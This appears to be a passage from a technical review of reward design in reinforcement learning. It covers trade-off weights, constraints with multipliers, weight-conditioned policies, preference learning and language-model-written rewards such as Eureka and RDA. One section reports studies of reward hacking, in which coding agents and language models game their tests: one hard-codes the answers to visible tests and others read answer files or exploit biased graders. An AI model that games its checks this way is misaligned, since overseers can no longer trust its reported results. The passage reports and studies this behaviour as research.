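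The first row of the table is the most relevant to a designer who is tuning weights. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong weights in four cases, and using a larger network did clear harm in only one. Longer training exposed a similar problem in Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, as one would expect from wrong weights. They start to matter only once the policy can no longer improve on every objective at once, so they can look good in a short training run.

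### Evidence from newer systems

Recent studies, which mostly test language models that write code or use software tools, support part of what Pan and colleagues found. In one coding environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters exploited the flawed evaluator at a rate of 0.48, and one with 14 billion at a rate of 0.65.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, and larger for longer programs. Among the worst 10% of runs, it grew by about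 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a measure of success. Some of it clearly is, since one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that tries honestly and fails to make its features work together produces the same gap, and weaker models presumably do this more often. The downward trend may therefore reflect programming skill more than willingness to cheat. The agents also searched for code that passed the tests, whereas Pan and colleagues trained policies on the flawed reward itself.

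How a model was trained seems to affect how often it cheats at least as much as its size does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. Because all of the later training differs between the two models, the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the answer file, cut exploits by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

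Even a learner with an exploitable reward may never find the flaw:

- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward. After preliminary fine-tuning that primed them to do so, others learned within 100 training steps, and two of them ended up exploiting it more than 96% of the time. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, never did.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the scoring of answers. Models exploited a bias towards self-praise on both datasets, but did not find the planted flaw in two other settings, probably because the behaviour it rewarded was too rare for them to stumble on.
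- *SimHack* (2026) found that the same initial model began to exploit a flaw at very different times under different training recipes. A model that exploited it more often at the start did not necessarily take it up sooner.

The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons. A stronger learner can do more damage with a flawed reward, but whether it does depends on the learning context, just as the ranking of rewards did in Hungry Thirsty. None of these newer studies varied the weights on competing objectives, so the four cases from Pan and colleagues are still the most direct evidence of how those weights affect behaviour.

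### Why the total reward hides the problem

A rising total reward only shows that gains exceeded losses. If a scheduler's throughput term rises by 0.4 and its fairness term falls by 0.1, the total rises by 0.3, so the training curve looks like progress. The larger the imbalance in effective weights, the less a collapse in the minor term affects the curve. In the Wi-Fi network, a curve of successful transmissions would rise towards 1.8 and level off. Only separate curves for each access point would show that the second one had almost stopped transmitting.

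*What Broke & Why* describes a language model trained to search for answers. The reward was about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model's answers still looked busy, well formatted and grounded in sources. The paper reports that doubling the maximum output length did not help, and attributes the problem to the structure of the reward.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose keeping a separate, unweighted total for each reward term, so that a designer can compare policies trained with different weights. Plotting these totals during training also shows when performance on one objective begins to fall, which a table of final results would miss. In their own experiment, the separate curves show that a high α improves safety but worsens task performance. The combined reward would not show this, and its scale changes with α.

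Plotting each reward term separately shows the designer when weights are bad, but not when a term is missing. The traffic proxy includes average speed but not commute time, so its curve looks excellent while one car sits on the ramp. Similarly, the language model's reward did not include accuracy on held-out questions. To detect these failures, the designer has to know which task metrics to collect outside the reward.

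Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagging large differences. Each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task, where it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Hand-set weights that work

Collections of failures say little about how often hand-set weights fail, since a paper about a robot that walks as intended seldom dwells on its reward. Some do give measurements. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands with little power, and set the weight on power by hand:

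| Weight on power | Power | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 16.2 W | 8.3% |

The penalty saved about 8% of the power. Error rose from 0.079 to 0.083 metres per second, an increase much smaller than the variation in either policy's error. The researchers also tried the usual alternative, separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. The resulting policy used more power than most policies with the single power term, and results varied widely between policies. They found one weight easier to tune than three with different units, so part of their success came from choosing a better term.

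Some weights hardly affect the final behaviour. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) trained a traffic-signal controller to minimise average delay. The researchers added a large penalty for letting a side-street queue grow too long and another for changing the signal while a queue was still waiting at the green light. Training with and without these penalties produced nearly the same final network, but training converged much faster with them. The penalties were probably harmless because long queues already mean long delays, so they seldom conflicted with the main objective.

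Training can also produce good results when the objectives really conflict. The final Wi-Fi reward balances throughput against fairness with fixed weights. In one of the four main test layouts, training with this reward gave a total throughput of 1.35, compared with 0.87 for the standard Wi-Fi access method, and an average delay of 18 milliseconds instead of 83. A controller trained in a different layout still achieved a throughput of 1.21 and a delay of 20 milliseconds in this one.

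## Setting the trade-off without hand-tuned weights

Fixed weights worked in the final Wi-Fi controller, but only after Yu and colleagues had trained with two other rewards, which produced controllers that starved an access point. A designer can avoid part of this search by stating the trade-off in another form. Some methods accept a limit, such as a maximum latency, and adjust the weights during training to meet it. Others train one policy that works with any weights, so the operator can choose them after training. Designers can also infer the weights from rewards people have written or from runs they prefer.

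### Limits in place of weights

Suppose a contract allows an average latency of at most 50 ms, and the operator wants as much throughput as that permits:

maximise T(π) subject to L(π) ≤ 50

T(π) is the average throughput of policy π, and L(π) is its average latency in milliseconds. The usual way to solve such a problem turns the limit back into a weight. The Lagrangian puts both parts into one formula:

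ℒ(π, λ) = T(π) − λ·(L(π) − 50)

The number λ is called the multiplier and is never negative. If λ stays fixed, maximising this formula is the same as training on a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on throughput and −λ on latency. But the algorithm also changes λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(L(π) − 50))

where η sets the size of each change. The multiplier rises while latency is too high and falls while latency is below the limit. If it reaches zero, the limit has no effect.

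For example, suppose the ten-server scheduler can turn requests away and there is more demand than it can handle. Each server takes 20 ms per request on average, so the cluster can complete at most 500 requests per second. At x requests per second, the latency is 20/(1 − x/500) ms. If the scheduler finds its best policy before each update, with η = 0.04, the first few rounds are:

| Round | Multiplier | Requests per second | Latency |
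|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 400 | 100 ms |
| 2 | 3.00 | 327 | 58 ms |
| 3 | 3.31 | 318 | 55 ms |
| 4 | 3.51 | 313 | 53 ms |
| Eventually | 4.00 | 300 | 50 ms |

In practice, algorithms update the multiplier while the policy is still learning, so one training run can replace a grid search over weights.

A limit also stays correct after changes that would make a fixed weight wrong. If five of the ten servers fail, the multiplier that holds latency at 50 ms drops from 4 to 2, and the cluster completes 150 requests per second. With the weight fixed at 4, latency would be 35 ms, but the cluster would complete only 109 requests per second. This works only if the multiplier keeps adapting after training.

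The multiplier may never settle if the available policies are far apart. In the earlier server table, the operator wanted the lowest power that kept latency under 50 ms. Eight servers (53 ms) are best when the multiplier is just below 1.2 kW per 100 ms, and nine (45 ms) are best when it is just above. Eight servers exceed the latency limit, so the multiplier rises past 1.2 and the scheduler switches to nine. Latency is then within the limit, so the multiplier falls again. The scheduler runs nine servers about 40% of the time, so latency averages 50 ms and power averages 1.34 kW.

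That mixture uses less power than running nine servers all the time, so it is better if only the average matters. An operator who needs latency to stay below 50 ms at every hour would have to set a stricter limit. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that constrained problems can require policies that choose at random. A multiplier is still a weight, so it cannot single out B, the compromise in the earlier example with policies A, B and C.

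### Penalty grids against constraints

Roy compared hand-set penalties with constraints, using a video-game character that has to reach a goal in an arena. The character must also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The penalty version rewards progress and arrival, and subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement the character breaks at a given step.

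Roy tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each combination took one training run of 3 million steps:

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so all seven penalties satisfied it. Lava is often in the way, and only two pairs of penalties worked once Roy added the lava requirement, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced a usable agent. Good settings may exist between the points of such a coarse grid, and with only one run per setting, it is impossible to tell a bad penalty from bad luck.

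In the constrained version, each requirement has a cost that is 1 when the character breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average cost is the share of steps on which the character breaks the requirement, so the designer can write "at most 1%" without knowing the scale of the reward. Roy contrasts this with earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn which thresholds were plausible. For the scheduler, the cost could be 1 for each request that takes longer than 50 ms. A threshold of 1% would then limit the share of requests that are late, but not the length of their delays.

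The multipliers needed some care. In one test, Roy required the character never to touch the ground, which is impossible, and replaced this with a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase until the updates became so large that learning collapsed. Roy's remedy scales the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to 1:

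λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm adjusts each zₖ instead of adjusting the multiplier directly, a₀ is a constant, and the main reward gets whatever weight is left.

With this change, the character learned to navigate under each of five requirements separately. When Roy imposed all five together, the character met them but, like the scheduler that rejects every request, did nothing useful. It never learned to reach the goal, even after 10 million steps. This may be because the formula gave the main reward too little weight. If all five values of z are 2 above a₀, the main reward keeps only 1/(1 + 5e²) of the total weight, which is less than 3%.

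Roy made success a requirement too. The character had to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the multiplier on this requirement grew as long as the character fell short. This pushed the character through policies that broke the other requirements until it found one that met them all and reached the goal. It learned faster when the main reward, given for each bit of progress, was multiplied by either its own weight or the success multiplier, whichever was larger. In a larger game world with buildings and uneven ground, a character trained this way completed the task under four requirements, though training took up to 50 million steps.

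The comparison with the grids is uneven because the runs with five requirements lasted more than three times as long, and the ones that succeeded had an extra success term that the penalty version lacked. Some of the 343 settings might also have worked with longer runs and that term. But constraints still took far less computing time in total. Five runs of 10 million steps add up to 50 million, while the largest grid used over a billion and had fewer requirements to meet.

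### What a limit leaves open

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. A limit of 50 ms treats 49 ms and 25 ms as equally good, and the operator may not know how much a stricter limit would reduce throughput. The multiplier's final value gives some guidance. In the throughput example, a value of 4 means that relaxing the limit by 1 ms would let the cluster complete about four more requests per second.

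The limit may also be impossible to meet. No policy can bring average latency down to 15 ms if each request takes 20 ms to process. The multiplier would keep rising, and once it passed 25 the scheduler would reject every request. An operator who saw only the rejections might blame the learning algorithm rather than the limit.

A more serious problem for live systems is that the multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit. All four early rounds in the throughput example exceed 50 ms. Breaking the limit during training does no harm in a video game, and Roy's aim was to specify how the character behaves after training, not to keep it safe while it learns. A scheduler that trains on real customers' requests would need some other protection during training.

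### One policy for many weights

An operator who cannot name a threshold may still recognise a good result on seeing it. One way to offer a choice is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, but this takes as many runs as the grid searches did. A weight-conditioned policy avoids most of that cost by taking the weights as an input:

1. At the start of each run, draw a set of weights at random that add up to 1.
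2. Give these weights to the policy along with the state of the environment.
3. Train on the weighted sum that uses them.
4. After training, run the policy with a range of weights and record how well it does on each objective.
5. Let the operator choose from these results.

The scheduler would receive the queue lengths and two weights, one for latency (in hundreds of milliseconds) and one for power (in kilowatts). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it should learn to run nine servers, and with 0.1 and 0.9, it should learn to run six. A single policy could then produce every entry in the server table.

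The algorithm can also train on each recorded step under many different weightings, because the time a request waited does not depend on the weights. However, one network has to learn a whole family of policies, so it may do worse at a particular weighting than a policy trained only for that weighting.

### Re-weighting four objectives at run time

*TetraRL* (Li, Shirvani and Liu, 2026) uses a weight-conditioned policy to manage machines that keep learning after deployment, such as delivery robots. The robot has a separate policy for moving around, and TetraRL's controller decides how much computing that policy's training may use. It does this by changing processor frequencies and settings such as the amount of stored experience. The controller's four objectives are latency, the robot's task reward, memory and energy. If the battery runs low, a planning program can raise the weight on energy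 without retraining.

Li and colleagues argue that fixed limits are unsuitable here because the machine's resource use changes during training. In one run on an Atari game, memory use rose from 10.4% to 27.9% as the store of past experience filled up. They tested memory caps that stopped the program when exceeded. Every cap up to 28% ended training early, and caps of 32% and above had no effect. Similarly, a power cap of 6 watts stopped the run, while one of 7 watts had no effect.

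This is a good argument against limits that kill the program, but a weak one against the multipliers in Roy's experiments. A multiplier could have made the controller store less experience as memory use approached the limit, which a cap that can only abort the program cannot do. TetraRL itself keeps some limits as a backup, in a layer that overrides settings it predicts to be unsafe. Li and colleagues do not promise that this layer prevents every violation, since measurements and frequency changes take time.

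The largest reported savings have little to do with re-weighting. On CartPole, a simulation in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, TetraRL cut training time with one algorithm from 193 seconds to 20 by stopping as soon as a single episode reached the maximum score. The other methods used their full budget of 50,000 samples, but they could have stopped early too. One perfect episode also does not show that the learner can balance the pole reliably. On a longer version of the task, where each method used the same number of samples, TetraRL took 268 seconds and R3, an earlier controller that manages latency and memory, took 267.

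A better test of the trade-offs is the hypervolume, which measures the range of results that a set of policies can match or beat, starting from a fixed poor result. Li and colleagues compared TetraRL with an earlier multi-objective scheduler on two small computers, the Orin Nano and the more powerful Orin AGX:

| Computer and task | Hypervolume, in thousandths (TetraRL / earlier scheduler) | Average number of Pareto-optimal results (TetraRL / earlier scheduler) |
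|---|---|---|
| Nano, CartPole | 1.45 / 1.26 | 1.9 / 2.3 |
| Nano, job scheduling | 0.124 / 0.107 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| AGX, CartPole | 4.23 / 3.93 | 1.6 / 4.0 |
| AGX, job scheduling | 0.405 / 0.671 | 3.7 / 9.0 |

TetraRL has the larger hypervolume in three of the four rows. In the last row, the earlier scheduler's results varied so much that Li and colleagues treat the two as tied. But TetraRL found fewer distinct trade-offs in every row, and on CartPole it averaged fewer than two, so an operator who changed the weights there would have had almost no alternatives to choose from. The evaluation also kept the weights fixed within each run, so it does not measure how well the controller responds to a change partway through.

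Most weight-conditioned policies still maximise a weighted sum, so they miss the same compromises as hand-set weights. Some researchers give the network a target result instead of weights. In another chapter of the thesis, Roy trained a molecule-design program to aim for a chosen region of results, such as high scores on two properties at once. This method covered the possible trade-offs more completely than conditioning on weights did. For the scheduler, the input would be something like "45 ms at 1.4 kW", and the operator would again need some idea of what is achievable.

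### Why chance can hide the wanted policy

A learner can also keep a separate estimate of future return for each objective and apply the operator's rule to those estimates when it picks an action. These methods, called value-based, can handle rules that no weighted sum can express, but they have trouble when the environment is random.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a small game called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet and back, choosing one of three ways to travel on each leg. The indirect route is slow but always safe. The direct route is faster and succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. The ship should take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions.

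There are nine possible policies, of which these five matter most:

| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

The third row is the best policy that meets the 88% requirement. Ding and colleagues trained a standard multi-objective version of Q-learning 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. One run found this policy. Thirteen runs ended with the slower policy in the second row, and two ended with a policy that did not meet the requirement.

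The error comes from deciding one leg at a time. A ship that has reached the second planet has already survived the outward leg, so the direct route home appears to have a 90% success rate, which is good enough, and the learner always takes it. Only one leg can be risky if the whole mission's success rate is to stay above 88%, so the learner must then take the safe route out. It would do better to take the risk on the way out, where the direct route saves an average of 6.5 units of time, compared with 2.1 on the way home. To choose correctly, the learner would have to account for the ships lost on the outward leg.

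Noise in the estimated success rate makes matters worse. At the learning rate used, 0.01, an estimate of a 90% success rate typically varies by about two percentage points. The desired policy exceeds the threshold by exactly two points, so a short run of failures can make it look unacceptable. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, the noise faded, but all 20 runs produced the same wrong policy.

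They then tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Wanted policy found, fixed learning rate | Wanted policy found, decaying learning rate | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 for a failed mission | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Found in 0 of 20 runs after they added one more stop to the outward leg |
| Track average results over all missions | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Found in 0 of 20 runs after they swapped the travel times of the two legs |
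| Choose the whole policy before departure | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially |

The last remedy eliminates the problem in a game with two decisions and nine policies. Ten decisions of the same kind would give 59,049 policies, and a realistic scheduler has far more.

These experiments trained one policy for one threshold, so they do not directly test weight-conditioned policies like TetraRL's. A weighted sum avoids the error because its average is the same whether the learner adds it up leg by leg or over the whole mission. By the figures in the table, however, no weights on success and time would make the wanted policy the best choice in this game. Using the fourth row's policy on two missions in three and the first row's on the rest gives the same 90% success rate with an average time of 13.0 instead of 14.5. Weights and multipliers would therefore lead to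 one of those two policies or a mixture of them, so an operator who needs a single predictable policy cannot get the right one this way.

### From a stated intent to weights

Weight-conditioned policies leave open how an operator who thinks in terms of outcomes should choose the weights. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe a system from Ericsson that automates this step for mobile networks. It has three parts:

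- An interpreter, built from small language models, turns an operator's request into a template that lists objectives and limits.
- An optimiser searches for weights that satisfy the template. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next weights to try, and updates them once a second.
- A weight-conditioned controller decides how much data to pack into each transmission, in less than a millisecond.

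The controller has two objectives, to deliver many bits per packet and to use little of the radio channel, and their weights add up to 1. With almost no weight on delivered bits, it transmits cautiously and makes almost no errors, but throughput is low. With almost all the weight on delivered bits, about 60% of transmissions fail. Throughput peaks when the weight on delivered bits is about 0.34. An operator who wanted more throughput might well have moved that weight towards 1 and lowered throughput instead, so it makes sense to let a program search for the weight.

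In one simulated test, the request was to maximise total throughput while guaranteeing 99.99% reliability for one group of users. The optimiser settled on a weight near 0 for that group and about 0.45 for ordinary broadband users. Reliability exceeded 99.99% for 94% of the two-minute run, which is impressive for a changing radio channel but short of the requested guarantee. The group had fewer transmission errors than with the standard method or a conventional learned controller.

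In another test, the operator wanted high total throughput and at least 7 megabits per second for streaming users "whenever possible", but users with poor reception could not reach that rate however much of the channel they received. When the optimiser reported repeated violations, the interpreter lowered the target. This freed capacity for users with better reception, and total throughput rose by 4.79%.

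The wording of that request allowed some flexibility. But Demirel and colleagues also suggest that the interpreter could relax the 99.99% reliability target if reception stayed bad, and an operator who has promised a customer that figure may not want software to make that decision. Fairness terms are also meant to prevent trade-offs like this one, which lower a target for the worst-served users to raise the total.

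The language model can also mistranslate the request. Before fine-tuning, it always produced a correctly formatted template, but only 11.3% of its templates had the right objectives and limits. Fine-tuning raised this to 98%, and the remaining errors were all in the limits. About one request in 50 would therefore give the network a wrong limit in a template that looks valid, so an operator should check the template before the optimiser acts on it.

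### Written rewards as evidence

Another approach starts from the reward a designer has already written, and treats it as a clue to what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that the designer tested the reward in some training environments and kept it because it produced good behaviour there. The program then works backwards to the weights w that the designer might really have had in mind:

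P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × P(written reward | w, training environments)

The last factor is high if the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environments also scores well under w.

Suppose the scheduler's designer wrote an exchange rate of 0.8 kW per 100 ms and tested it at 250 requests per second. The result was eight servers, which the designer liked. Any rate between 0.6 and 1.2 would have produced the same result, so the test supports all of them equally. At 300 requests per second, rates between 0.6 and 1.0 give nine servers and rates between 1.0 and 1.2 give ten. A program that simply optimizes the written reward would run nine. One that uses inverse reward design can detect that the test doesn't show whether nine or ten is right, and either ask the designer or choose the more cautious option.

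The same reasoning covers objectives that the designer forgot. In the main example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer's test maps contain no lava, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether crossing lava is acceptable. An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward avoids the lava, but it is also cautious in every other unfamiliar situation, including harmless ones.

Roy finds the approach interesting for changing environments but sets it aside because the thesis deals with fixed ones. The approach also depends on the written reward working well where the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues found that five of 30 experts submitted rewards that were invalid even in the easiest layouts of Hungry Thirsty, and inference from such a reward would start from misleading evidence.

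### A separate reward for each environment

Several written rewards give better evidence of what the designer wants than one does. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a different reward for each training environment. A program then multiplies together the evidence from each reward to find a single set of weights that explains all of them.

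Suppose the designer of the scheduler first considers only the load of 250 requests per second and chooses eight servers, which implies a rate between 0.6 and 1.2. For the load of 300, the designer chooses ten, which implies a rate above 1.0. Only rates between 1.0 and 1.2 fit both choices. The designer never had to search for one rate that worked at both loads, which usually takes going back and forth between them.

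Ratner and colleagues tested the method in user studies on grid worlds and on motion planning for a robot arm. Participants were faster when they designed a reward for each environment separately than when they tuned one reward on all of them together. They also found it easier and produced better rewards. The advantage was greatest when each environment involved only some of the relevant features, which made each design problem simpler than the whole.

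The time savings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A planner can compute what a robot arm will do under a new reward without training, while a scheduler may need a day of training after each change. The designer's choices can also contradict each other. If the designer wants six servers at 250 requests per second and ten at 300, no single exchange rate fits both. One choice may have been a mistake, or the designer's real preference may not be a weighted sum.

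### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to write any reward at all. In preference-based learning, a program shows a person pairs of runs and fits a reward to the answers. A common model assumes that the chance of preferring run A to run B depends on the difference between their returns:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B)))

The person should choose A 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. The program adjusts the weights to make the person's actual answers as likely as possible. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses the same kind of judgement to check a reward written by hand rather than to produce one.

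An operator who wants latency just under 50 ms would prefer nine servers (45 ms, 1.4 kW) to eight (53 ms, 1.3 kW). If that answer is reliable, the exchange rate must be above 1.2. The operator would also prefer nine servers to ten (40 ms, 1.5 kW), so the rate must be below 2.0. From these two answers, the designer gets the range that previously had to be found by training policies. However, the operator first needs to see runs with eight, nine and ten servers, which a weight-conditioned policy can conveniently produce.

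The fitted weights can still lead to a poor choice, because the operator had a limit in mind and the program has replaced it with an exchange rate. If the program settles on a rate of 1.6, in the middle of that range, it will run eight servers when traffic falls to 200 requests per second, although seven would keep latency at 47 ms and use less power.

Rare events are another weak point. If a server crashes once in 1,000 steps and each clip lasts 100 steps, only about 18% of pairs include a crash, so most answers contain no information about how bad crashes are.

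Collecting enough answers from people is slow, so language models are an attractive substitute. In February 2026, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic applied preference learning to urban traffic, using a language model to supply the labels. A language model can label thousands of pairs, but if it is told only that traffic should flow well, its labels will set the trade-off between keeping the main road moving and making side streets wait. The reward would then reflect a preference that nobody in the city has stated. Comparing a sample of the labels with the answers of traffic engineers and residents would at least show where they differ.

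### What a person still has to decide

The best method depends on which question the operator can answer. A company with a latency clause in its contracts already has a threshold, so asking its engineers for an exchange rate would make little sense. The company still needs to know whether the threshold is achievable and whether it applies on average or at all times. If priorities change, as they do for a robot with a draining battery, a weight-conditioned policy is more useful because somebody can choose a new trade-off without retraining. The result still depends on how good the trade-offs the policy offers are, as TetraRL's CartPole results show.

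Judgements suit people who can recognise good service but have no numbers in mind. They require the most care in choosing examples, because a person cannot object to a crash or a starved user that never appears in the clips. An operator can also combine the methods, for instance by using comparisons to discover that latency matters only above 50 ms and then setting that as a limit.

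## Automating the loop with language models

Most of the methods above still need a person to write the reward terms. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which a language model writes the whole reward function as program code, then revises it after receiving the results of training. Most later systems follow the pattern of Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Eureka searches for a reward as follows:

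1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
4. A fitness function scores each policy, and the program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
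5. GPT-4 receives the winning code, with the values of each term and the fitness score at several points during training, and writes 16 revised versions.
6. The program continues for five rounds, and runs the whole search five times from scratch.

This adds up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidate rewards per task. The fitness function has the same role as the task metric M in the reward design problem, and someone has to supply it to Eureka. On 20 of Eureka's 29 test tasks, the fitness is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

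In one published revision, GPT-4 rewrote its reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target angle. The first version summed a reward for matching the target angle and the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it mistakenly rewarded the hand for moving its fingers away. The revised code replaced the distance with a term that falls as distance grows, made the angle term stricter and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The new total was a weighted sum with weights chosen by GPT-4: 0.5 × angle + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty.

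### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 (83%) overall.

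Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written rewards under learning settings that suited the human-written ones. But Eureka had the advantage of hundreds of attempts, and it picked its rewards with the same fitness function used in the final comparison. The human designers may also have cared about qualities that the fitness function doesn't measure.

Feedback on separate reward terms seemed to help. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks in the first collection. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32.

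On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also gave Eureka the human-written reward as a starting point, and the resulting reward beat both the human one and the one Eureka wrote without it. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. Participant P25's reward for Hungry Thirsty is an example.

Eureka can also work without a fitness function if a person describes what is wrong with each policy. Ma and colleagues used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of the result and of a policy from Eureka's ordinary search. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it made the humanoid run more slowly. The humanoid's gait was also steadier, a quality the ordinary search did not select for.

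### Judging behaviour from video

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka's reward led a humanoid robot to throw a package to its destination, although the instructions were to stand behind the package, keep contact and push. Throwing the package there gets the same success score as pushing it gently.

Their system, RDA, replaces the fitness score with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model first splits the instructions into subtasks and writes rewards with one term for each subtask. After the agent trains, the model receives video frames from several runs, gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 and writes an explanation of the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises the list of subtasks and the reward code.

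In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The model attributed this to the reward for moving the package, which it judged had effectively outweighed the reward for hand contact. It multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact score of whichever hand was touching less, rather than raising the weight on contact. Pushing with the torso then earned no reward for moving the package. Over the later rounds, the score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the robot had already been delivering the package every time.

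Lee and colleagues tested 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms and four tasks for humanoids, with the same model and training budget for both automated methods. "Alignment" is how well the behaviour follows the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
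| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA improved alignment a lot but slightly reduced success. Most of the alignment gain seems to come from video analysis. In a separate test on two tasks, adding video analysis to Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks then added only 0.02.

GPT-5 guided the search, and another language model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores. If both models misjudge a behaviour in the same way, RDA will have learned to exploit the error and the final alignment score will not show it. This problem does not affect the success rates.

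RDA also has trouble when subtasks compete. In a basketball task, the humanoid has to catch a ball and then throw it into the hoop, but the reward for catching kept it from exploring throws. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy an input that indicates the current subtask.

### Six methods with one training budget

Researchers who develop a new method usually choose their own tasks, language model and learning algorithm to test it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 published methods as different settings of one program. The paper compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward.

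A search trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, usually for 1 million steps each, which comes to 40 policies and 40 million steps. The paper's worked example of a budget uses ten candidates per round, for a total of 50 million steps. CARD, one of the six methods, trains only one candidate at a time and used about a tenth as many steps as the others.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and improves them separately, did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came behind RDA on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than expected given its small budget.

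The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

| Choice | What changes |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | The program evaluates the policy from the point in training when its return was highest, not from the end |
| Summarised feedback | The language model receives a summary of the evaluation |
| Task success as the score | The program ranks candidates by whether they complete the task |
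| Four-turn history | The language model receives the last four exchanges when it writes a new reward |

Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, roughly one would look clearly helpful by chance with 95% confidence intervals, so one of these four results may be due to chance.

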